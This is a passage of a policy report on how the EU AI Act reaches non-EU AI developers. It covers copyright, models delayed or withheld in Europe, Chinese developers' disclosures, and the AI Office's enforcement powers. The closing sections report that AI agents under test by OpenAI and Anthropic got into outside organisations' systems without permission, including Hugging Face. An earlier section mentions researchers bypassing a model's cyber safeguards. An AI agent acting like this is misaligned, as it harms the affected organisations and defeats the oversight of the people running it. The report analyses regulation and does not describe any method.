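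Szpunar's advice on chatbot answers is less favourable to Google. Gemini can retrieve articles from the web while it answers a question. In his view, whether this infringes the publisher's right depends partly on whether the chatbot bypassed a barrier such as a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer merely reports facts or recognisably reuses the article's wording, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent to its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against it.

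*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that EU law can regulate these answers without breaching the territorial principle. A judgment that agrees might change little outside Europe, because Google could shorten Gemini's news summaries for European users and leave them unchanged in Canada. Retrieval happens after training, so this wouldn't require a different model.

### American lawsuits as a rival explanation

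American developers also face copyright claims at home, where courts decide case by case whether training is fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two Californian judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025, though one said such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic separately agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and a court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

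The settlement gives every developer a strong reason to avoid pirated books, whatever the Code requires. If signatories now buy more books or check their sources more carefully, American law may well be a bigger reason than the Code's commitment on lawful access. Anthropic disclosed in an EU training-data summary that it had used "acquired physical texts", but this doesn't show which legal risk, if any, it was responding to.

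American law gives developers less reason to respect opt-outs, because a developer whose training is fair use doesn't need the rightsholder's permission. It might still obey robots.txt while the law is unsettled, to avoid creating evidence of bad faith that a publisher could use in court. Quintais argues that the EU's rules on text and data mining, despite their flaws, set clearer conditions than an open-ended exception like fair use. A cautious developer might therefore follow the EU rules everywhere, even if it doubted that recital 106 was binding.

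Compliance with robots.txt can't show which of these pressures matters most, because crawlers followed it before any of them existed. Better evidence of EU influence would be crawlers starting, after August 2025, to avoid the piracy sites on the European lists or to recognise opt-outs in image metadata. American courts have given developers much less reason to make either change.

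## Models and features withheld or changed in the European Union

Companies have kept several AI models and features out of the EU or released them there late, which shows they can treat Europe separately. When EU law was the cause, it was usually data protection law or the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open up to rivals. In 2026, Europeans also had to wait for the most powerful cybersecurity models, mainly because of American export controls and fears of misuse. No known case clearly results from the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

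### How often models reach Europe late

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the broadest count, covering 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU. Europeans had to wait only once for the model ranked as the world's most capable at the time. In 2024, Anthropic opened the Claude 3 Opus web app to them 71 days late, though European software firms could use the model through the API from the first day.

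GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases in the EU and the UK. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. The main legal obstacle was data protection, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video were affected more than text models.

The UK is a useful comparison because its data protection law is much like the EU's, but it has neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act. It still had well over half as many delays as the EU. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how data protection law applies to language models.

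GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. Its data cover only the first ten months in which the duties applied and none of the period in which the AI Office can impose fines, so an effect could still appear. But delays became rarer over time, and between January and May 2026 none of the four companies withheld or delayed a publicly released model in the EU. If the duties were leading developers to withhold or delay models, such cases should have been more common in those months than in earlier years.

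Companies most often blame late launches in the EU on the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and data protection law, according to Euronews. But such statements are partly lobbying, so GovAI's case-by-case assessment is better evidence.

### The main cases and their causes

The table lists the best-known cases since 2024. "No EU law" means that the known reasons for a restriction lie elsewhere.

| Date | Model or feature | What happened in the EU | Company's stated reason | Law involved |
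|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Web app 71 days late, API on time | None known | Unclear |
| June 2024 | Apple Intelligence on iPhone and iPad | Delayed until spring 2025 | Having to open its devices to rivals | Digital Markets Act |
| September 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Unpredictable European regulation | Mainly data protection |
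| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 | Same exclusion | None in the licence | Probably data protection |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Almost no European access until June | Danger of misuse in cyberattacks | No EU law |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Offered only to vetted users, as elsewhere | Danger of misuse in cyberattacks | No EU law |
| June 2026 | Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | Withheld, with no date for release | Having to open its devices to rivals | Digital Markets Act |
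| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Suspended worldwide | Order from the US government | US export controls |
| July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Returned first to US organisations | Talks with the US government about wider access | No EU law |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not available to the EU's cybersecurity agency | None known | No EU law |

Meta's licences are the hardest cases to classify. In July 2024, the company said it would keep its upcoming multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its dispute at the time was with data protection authorities over training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. That September, the Llama 3.2 licence barred companies based in the EU from building on the image models, but people in the EU could still use products that companies elsewhere had built on them.

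Both Llama exclusions came before the AI Act's model duties began in August 2025. Meta may have had those duties in mind when it released Llama 4 that April, but an earlier release suggests they were not the reason for the exclusions. In July 2024, Meta let Europeans download the largest Llama 3.1 model, a text model. A company trying to escape the Act's heaviest duties would have withheld that model first, because it was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

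### Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone

Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, on 8 June 2026. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that users in the EU would get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple Watches in the EU would also go without it, because a watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. This was the second such delay, as Stan (2026) notes in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

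Apple said that the Digital Markets Act would force it to let any virtual assistant read users' private data and control their other apps. It had proposed phasing in an intermediary called Trusted System Agent over 18 months, while Siri AI was already available, but said the Commission refused. According to Newsday, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", since nothing in the law prohibits new products. The two accounts are compatible because the law lets Apple launch the assistant, but on a condition that Apple won't accept.

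People in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac laptop but not on an iPhone. The AI Act can't explain this difference, because its duties attach to the model and would apply whichever device it ran on. The Digital Markets Act could explain it, because the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under that law, but not those of the Mac or the Vision Pro.

### Who in Europe could use the strongest cyber models

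Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The members were 12 large American companies and about 40 other organisations. That month, POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder.

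European banks were especially keen to get access to Mythos, because criminals with a similar model could attack them. The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported on 21 April that they might get it within days or weeks. They were still waiting four weeks later, and Payment Expert (2026) attributed the delay to the US government, which feared that such capabilities could spread too widely abroad. The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that BNP Paribas and other European institutions were meanwhile helping Mistral develop an alternative.

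OpenAI opened its restricted model to Europeans much faster than Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. Within days the company had offered access to European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities, and to the AI Office. According to Quartz, the Commission described its talks with Anthropic as at a "different stage". TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* names Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and Telefónica among the companies already using GPT-5.5. But the ordinary version was on general sale by then, so the list doesn't show which companies had the cyber version.

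OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code and were restricting their cyber models everywhere. They faced the same EU rules, so those rules can't explain why one offered access in Europe within days and the other took months.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, subject to security checks. They included organisations in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also just offered a place to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic and ENISA still had to agree on how the agency would keep Claude Mythos secure.

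On 9 June, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time and therefore suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of US organisations. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

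The Commission said the offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" by 1 July, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September. ENISA also had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had received GPT-5.6-Cyber earlier.

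By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, again only to vetted partners. Neither ENISA nor the British government's AI testing institute had it, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The AI Act doesn't apply in Britain, so the institute's exclusion is a further sign that EU law wasn't the obstacle.

The Act may have helped Europeans get access to Mythos. In May, according to IAPP, the Commission said it would make sure it received access if it needed it once its enforcement powers began in August. ENISA got the model less than six weeks after the powers took effect. However, Anthropic made its offer two months before that date, and the American order and the talks over security explain much of the wait. ENISA also uses Mythos only for defence, which is different from the AI Office testing it as a regulator.

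Keeping Mythos 5 from most Europeans would not have reduced Anthropic's duties under the AI Act by much. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic sells Fable 5 throughout the EU. The duties for models with systemic risk therefore probably apply to that model whether or not any European bank can use Mythos 5.

### Where a developer can separate Europe

A developer can treat Europeans differently in its terms of use, in a product, on the servers that run the model, or in the model's weights. Making the change in any of the first three usually costs the developer little money.

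A developer can bar Europeans from using an open model by changing its licence, which takes a lawyer a few hours. Meta did this with its Llama licences, while the model files stayed the same for everyone. The exclusion is hard to enforce because people can copy open weights across borders and run them on their own computers, and Meta can do little beyond threatening legal action.

Offering a different version of a product in the EU takes some engineering, but companies already turn features on and off by country and device. Apple did this with Siri AI, and Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus to Europeans through its API but not its website. A company that does this has to maintain the restrictions and answer complaints, but it doesn't have to train another model.

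A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also vary the safeguards around it. Anthropic, for example, has two versions with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous cybersecurity requests. If they block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and can do work that Fable 5 refuses. A developer could similarly give European accounts stricter filters or send some of their requests to an older model.

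Developers cannot always separate customers on their servers, as the American order showed. They can sort customers by billing address or location fairly easily, but Anthropic had no reliable way to sort them by nationality, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. This is the mechanism Bradford describes, although the rule came from the US government.

Developers may also use one set of safeguards worldwide even when they could easily maintain several. The US government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's protections. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It then restored Fable 5 worldwide without announcing any regional differences, so European programmers also got the stricter filter.

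Changing the weights costs far more, though how much depends on the stage of training at which the change is made. A developer could fine-tune a European copy of a finished model to decline certain requests at a small fraction of the original training cost, but it would also have to test the copy separately, run it on dedicated servers and repeat the work after each update. Removing thousands of books is much harder. Nobody can reliably erase their influence from a finished model, so the developer would have to repeat pre-training without them.

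### Whether anyone has trained a separate EU model

No frontier developer is known to have trained a separate model for the EU. In every case in the table, the company delayed, withheld or restricted a model or feature that it also offered, or planned to offer, elsewhere. In their training-data summaries for the EU, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta also call their models by the names they sell them under in other countries. Running a model in a Frankfurt data centre, as some European customers request, doesn't change its weights.

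There is little official information about which models and features are withheld or changed in the EU. When journalists asked the Commission in September 2026 about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, it would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), which cites the German technology site heise. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on company announcements, and a company might not announce that Europeans were getting a different model.

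However, a separate European model would be difficult to hide for long. Many firms use the same model in both America and Europe and test it on their own tasks, so they would probably notice if the European answers were consistently different. They might miss a lightly fine-tuned copy, but they would probably notice a model trained without a large part of the usual data, which is the kind of separate version a strict copyright duty would be most likely to produce.

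## Chinese and other non-Western developers

DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have published training-data summaries for the EU. Three other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), appear not to have done so. None of the seven had signed the Code as of September 2026. EU law has therefore changed what some Chinese developers publish, but there is hardly any evidence that it has changed how they test or secure their models.

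### Representatives and the open-weight exemption

Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the provider's technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

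A representative gives the AI Office someone in Europe to question about a developer in Hangzhou. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, wrote in December 2026 that the AI Office's first requests for information showed it expected providers to have appointed one. DeepSeek names no representative in its documentation for DeepSeek-V4, the open-weight model it released in April 2026. This is weak evidence that it has none, because Article 54 doesn't require a developer to announce the appointment, and DeepSeek may not need a representative.

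DeepSeek releases V4 under the MIT License, which seems permissive enough for the open-weight exemption. If so, DeepSeek doesn't have to appoint an EU representative or prepare technical documentation for V4 unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. DeepSeek also sells access to V4 through an API, but that probably doesn't disqualify the model, since anyone can download the same weights for free.

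The larger version, V4-Pro, is remarkably close to the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Training such a model takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology (2026), a company that supplies training data. Pre-training therefore took about

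$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

This estimate is 3% below the threshold, well within the formula's margin of error. It also leaves out later training, which counts towards the total under the Act's recital 111, and DeepSeek drew on more than ten specialist models at that stage. V4-Pro may therefore be in the systemic-risk tier. If it is, DeepSeek loses the exemption and must also meet the duties in Article 55. DeepSeek hasn't published a compute figure that would settle this.

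Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's tier. A legal commentary for Chinese readers, Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), equates the threshold with about 70 billion parameters. V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's model, has 285 billion but activates only 13 billion for each token. If DeepSeek trained it on the same amount of text as the larger version, pre-training took about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold.

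### European firms that host or modify the weights

European companies have good reasons to use Chinese models. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, and Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, according to Huxiu. A firm can also run downloaded weights on its own servers, where no foreign government can switch them off. But then the firm that earns money from the model in Europe is often not the firm responsible for it under the AI Act.

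Suppose a software firm in Lyon downloads V4-Pro, runs it on its own servers and sells an assistant that reviews contracts. Under the Commission's guidelines, DeepSeek remains the provider of the model. The Lyon firm is responsible for its assistant and must, for example, make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The calculations for this example use the estimate above.

The firm then fine-tunes the model on 2 billion tokens of French contracts, which takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. It would become a provider only if it used more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which is about 5,500 times as much. To do that, it would have to train the model on about 11 trillion tokens, which is unlikely for a firm that downloads a free model to save money.

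| What the Lyon firm does | Who is responsible for the model |
|---|---|
| Hosts V4-Pro unchanged and builds a product on it | DeepSeek |
| Fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens | DeepSeek |
| Trains it on another 12 trillion tokens | The firm for its changes, DeepSeek for the original |
| Sells a product in the EU containing a model whose developer has explicitly excluded distribution there | The firm |

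In almost every realistic case, the AI Office has to deal with the Chinese developer. This weakens the market pressure that Bradford's theory depends on. If DeepSeek had to leave the EU, it would lose its API customers there, but it earns nothing from downloads, and copies of its models already on European servers would keep working.

Some large companies publish a summary for a modified model anyway. AI Accountability Lab lists one from Microsoft for MAI-DS-R1, its modified version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released the original in January 2025, so DeepSeek's own summary isn't due until August 2027. Microsoft's summary doesn't show that the company's changes passed the one-third mark, because Microsoft has also posted summaries for several old models that don't need them yet.

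### What the seven Chinese developers have published

The grades in the table are from 2 December 2026 and use Blankvoort and colleagues' scoring method. The last column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June.

| Developer | Training-data summaries, with grades for transparency and usefulness | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|
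| MiniMax | M3: C+ and C; H3 awaiting grades | Not assessed |
| Tencent | Hy3: C+ and C | Not assessed |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro, Seedance 2.0 and Seedance 2.5: C and D+; Seedream 5.0 Pro: C and D | Not assessed |
| DeepSeek | V4: D+ and D+ | None |
| Alibaba | None listed | None |
| Moonshot | None listed | Not assessed |
| Z.ai | None listed | None |

The Chinese summaries are not much worse than the American ones. MiniMax and Tencent got the same grades as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and their summaries were more useful than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. DeepSeek did badly, but Midjourney and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lower on transparency.

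By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It later found summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. Summaries are hard to find, so these may already have been online for some time, but the sequence suggests that some Chinese developers published only once the AI Office could fine them.

Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't on the tracker's list of missing summaries either. That doesn't show they have complied, because the list is preliminary. If the three companies have placed new models on the EU market since August 2025, they must publish summaries for them, even if the weights are open.

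Alibaba is the hardest case for Bradford's theory to explain. It has something to lose in Europe, where Siemens is a major customer, yet the tracker lists nothing from it. Pressure on Chinese developers may grow, however. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that text models earn little in China and that a rising share of Chinese developers' revenue comes from abroad. DeepSeek is an exception. It is partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, so it has less commercial reason to satisfy European regulators.

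The Code's heavy safety chapter may not be the main reason Chinese developers didn't sign it. By August 2026, about 190 organisations, even Meta, had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which has no requirements on weapons or loss of control. Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among the signatories, and no major Chinese model developer took part. Huxiu suggests that promoting open weights in Europe could prompt Beijing to restrict their export, while staying out means closer scrutiny from EU regulators. This is speculation, but it would explain why these developers avoided both codes.

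### DeepSeek's documentation in English and Chinese

DeepSeek (2026) published a document called "Technical Documentation" for V4 within days of releasing the model. Its headings, such as "Model dependencies", "Distribution channels" and "Technical means for model integration", closely match those in the Commission's Model Documentation Form. DeepSeek doesn't mention the EU, but the form is the most likely source. Since V4 may be exempt from the EU's documentation requirement, DeepSeek may have written the document without having to.

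The document mostly covers what downstream firms should receive. DeepSeek gives the exact number of parameters, where the form asks only for a range, but leaves out training compute and energy, which the form reserves for regulators. The European Open Source AI Index suggests that Chinese companies may withhold details of their hardware to hide the use of smuggled chips. They may also withhold these figures for the same commercial reasons as some American developers.

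The documentation is also available outside Europe. DeepSeek (2026) has published a Chinese version with the same contents, and its public *Transparency* page lists model cards for V4 and for V3.2, which was released in December 2025. DeepSeek is the only one of the seven for which there is clear evidence that EU-style documentation also appears in Chinese.

EU law probably explains the new layout of DeepSeek's V4 document better than it explains what the company disclosed about its data. DeepSeek writes that it pre-trained V4 on public data and licensed data, without naming a dataset, website or crawler. It used the same wording in an earlier disclosure, which Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* cites. DeepSeek also promises to respect intellectual property and personal privacy, but China's 2023 rules on generative AI require that too.

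### Chinese rules and promises as another explanation

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba's cloud division, and this hadn't changed by the following summer. Z.ai said it had 20 to 30 technical staff working on safety and a written policy of alerting a regulator if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. The policy doesn't provide for telling the public. The institute concluded that the three companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership.

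Mistral, a French company that signed the Code, also had no published framework and ranked below all three Chinese companies in the index. Being beyond the EU's easy reach therefore does not by itself explain why some developers have not published one.

Before the EU's duties began, Chinese developers had also promised to test their models. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, a ByteDance subsidiary and others signed a safety pledge that proposed a system for testing models. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that the pledge appeared in Chinese and English, and warns against assuming that the signatories meant the same thing by "safety" as Western developers do. China Daily reports that 17 companies have made such commitments.

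International promises have had less effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments, and MLex (2025) reported that 01.ai joined later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments, and that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of Chinese commitments. It also describes a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, in July 2025, just before the EU's duties began. Chinese developers therefore have a domestic framework to follow.

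The Chinese state mostly relies on guidance and testing for the most severe risks. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of 2025 covered catastrophic risks and open-source models in more detail than the first version (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Version 3.0 followed in September 2026 and also covers AI agents (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). Adding AI to China's Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

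In July 2025, CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, published safety tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine as medium risk and four as lower risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In February 2026, CAICT expanded its benchmark to focus much more on frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports. If a Chinese developer now tests its models for such risks, CAICT's programme may be a bigger reason than the Code.

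It is also hard to tell whether EU rules caused the changes Chinese developers made in autumn 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance had set up a safety department, and Moonshot's Kimi had new limits on cyber offence. EU enforcement had just begun, but China had also published its new framework and was holding talks on AI with the United States. Chinese policy is at least as plausible a cause of these changes as EU law, but it can't explain why four companies published summaries of their training data for the EU.

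### South Korea, Japan, India and the Gulf

No developer from South Korea, Japan, India or the Gulf appeared on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. The tracker doesn't list any either, whether among the summaries found or those marked as missing. Some of these companies may not offer a general-purpose model in the EU, in which case they have no duties under Chapter V.

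There is more evidence on safety frameworks, but it predates the Code. In METR's March 2025 comparison, the framework from South Korea's Naver had five of the nine elements METR compared, and the one from the Emirati firm G42 had all nine. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which asked them to publish such a framework, so those commitments are more likely than the Code to be the reason they did.

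Laws in countries without a frontier developer are weaker still on testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. No developer in those countries is known to have begun testing for harmful manipulation. If one did, its home law would probably not be the reason, so EU influence would be easier to identify than in California or China.

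## The AI Office's enforcement powers and how far they reach

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, the Office was known to have used only the mildest, the power to demand information. There was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model, ordered a developer to change one, opened formal proceedings or fined anyone. But some of the Office's questions were to American companies about how they test and contain models in their own laboratories, so the consequences could extend well beyond Europe.

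### From talks to a recall

The Commission prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which AI Office staff and a provider discuss how the provider meets its duties. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these talks the Office's "first tool of choice" and says they will continue after August, if anything more intensively. If the talks don't resolve a concern, the Commission can use its formal powers. The table's last column is a judgement about where each step would have its effect.

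| Formal step | When the Commission can take it | Where it would probably change something |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs documents or answers to assess compliance | Europe, unless preparing the answer leads the developer to change its practices |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Everywhere, if the developer fixes a weakness in the model itself |
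| Order to meet the duties on documentation, copyright, training-data summaries and representatives (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | Mainly Europe, apart from public documents |
| Order to add safeguards (Article 93) | When an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU | Everywhere for a retrained model, possibly only Europe for a filter |
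| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | Europe |
| Fine (Article 101) | When it finds an intentional or negligent breach | Wherever the developer changes its conduct to avoid another |

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. A company's lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible for the content.

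An evaluation is much more intrusive. *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and allows the Office to appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what evaluators may ask for, including the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model. Evaluators can have at least as much access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which would prevent the developer from learning the test questions and preparing later models for them.

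The Commission adopted the final version of these procedural rules on 20 July, and they entered into force on 10 August. The law firm CMS reported on the proposal in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), when it was open for comment in March and April.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures from a provider, but a provider that ignores a request can be fined. The Commission must evaluate a model before requesting new safeguards against a systemic risk, yet the text doesn't require an evaluation before it asks the provider to take the model off the market. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for removing a model.

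A provider can also offer to reduce a systemic risk itself, and the Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter. In an emergency, the procedural rules let the Commission block a model from the market before opening proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If $T$ is the turnover in millions of euros, the maximum is

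$$\max(0.03 \times T,\ 15)$$

The table applies this to two invented developers.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | 300 million euros | 20 billion euros |
| 3% of turnover | 9 million euros | 600 million euros |
| Maximum fine | 15 million euros | 600 million euros |
| Maximum fine as a share of turnover | 5% | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. Below that, the fixed sum applies, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. But the Commission must keep any fine proportionate and take into account commitments the provider made under the Code.

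The same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a required measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for unanswered requests and refused access, but the official text contains no such maximum.

Because the cap depends on worldwide turnover, a fine can be large compared with what a company earns in Europe. If the large developer makes 15% of its sales in the EU, the maximum fine equals a fifth of a year's European revenue. If it makes only 2% there, the fine could exceed a year's European revenue, and leaving might be cheaper. A developer that left could still be liable for its earlier conduct. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the time limits, under which the Commission has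 five years to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for information restart that period, generally up to a limit of ten years. Collecting the money would be harder if the company had no assets in Europe.

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it imposes a fine. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A case that began in late 2026 could therefore take years to finish.

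### What the AI Office asked, and whom

In the first year, the AI Office relied on informal talks, an approach Mätzler describes as very cooperative. Its first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the requests two days later in an interview for the Euractiv article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked them how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

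The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send requests to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. Christoph had suggested in May that the AI Office could question every signatory to establish what normal compliance looked like. The Office instead concentrated on these gaps, which saves staff time but gives it less basis for comparing companies.

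It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received their first formal requests as part of the August batch or later. In September the Commission said only that it was in close contact with both, according to KIberblick. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies over AI agents that had got into other organisations' systems. Citing the Euronews report, Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) says that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

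In November the Commission followed up with both companies, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news service Rapporteur, which quotes a Commission spokesperson on the questions.

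The Commission had issued no AI fines by December 2026, which is normal by the standard of its early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission had also announced no AI proceedings by December 2026, which may suggest a slower start, but it had more staff and experience for the platform cases.

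### Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained access without permission to the computer systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face. The models involved were not yet on the EU market, and the Act's drafters did not make clear whether the AI Office's powers cover such models.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent had been put into service because it had escaped from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI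 Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

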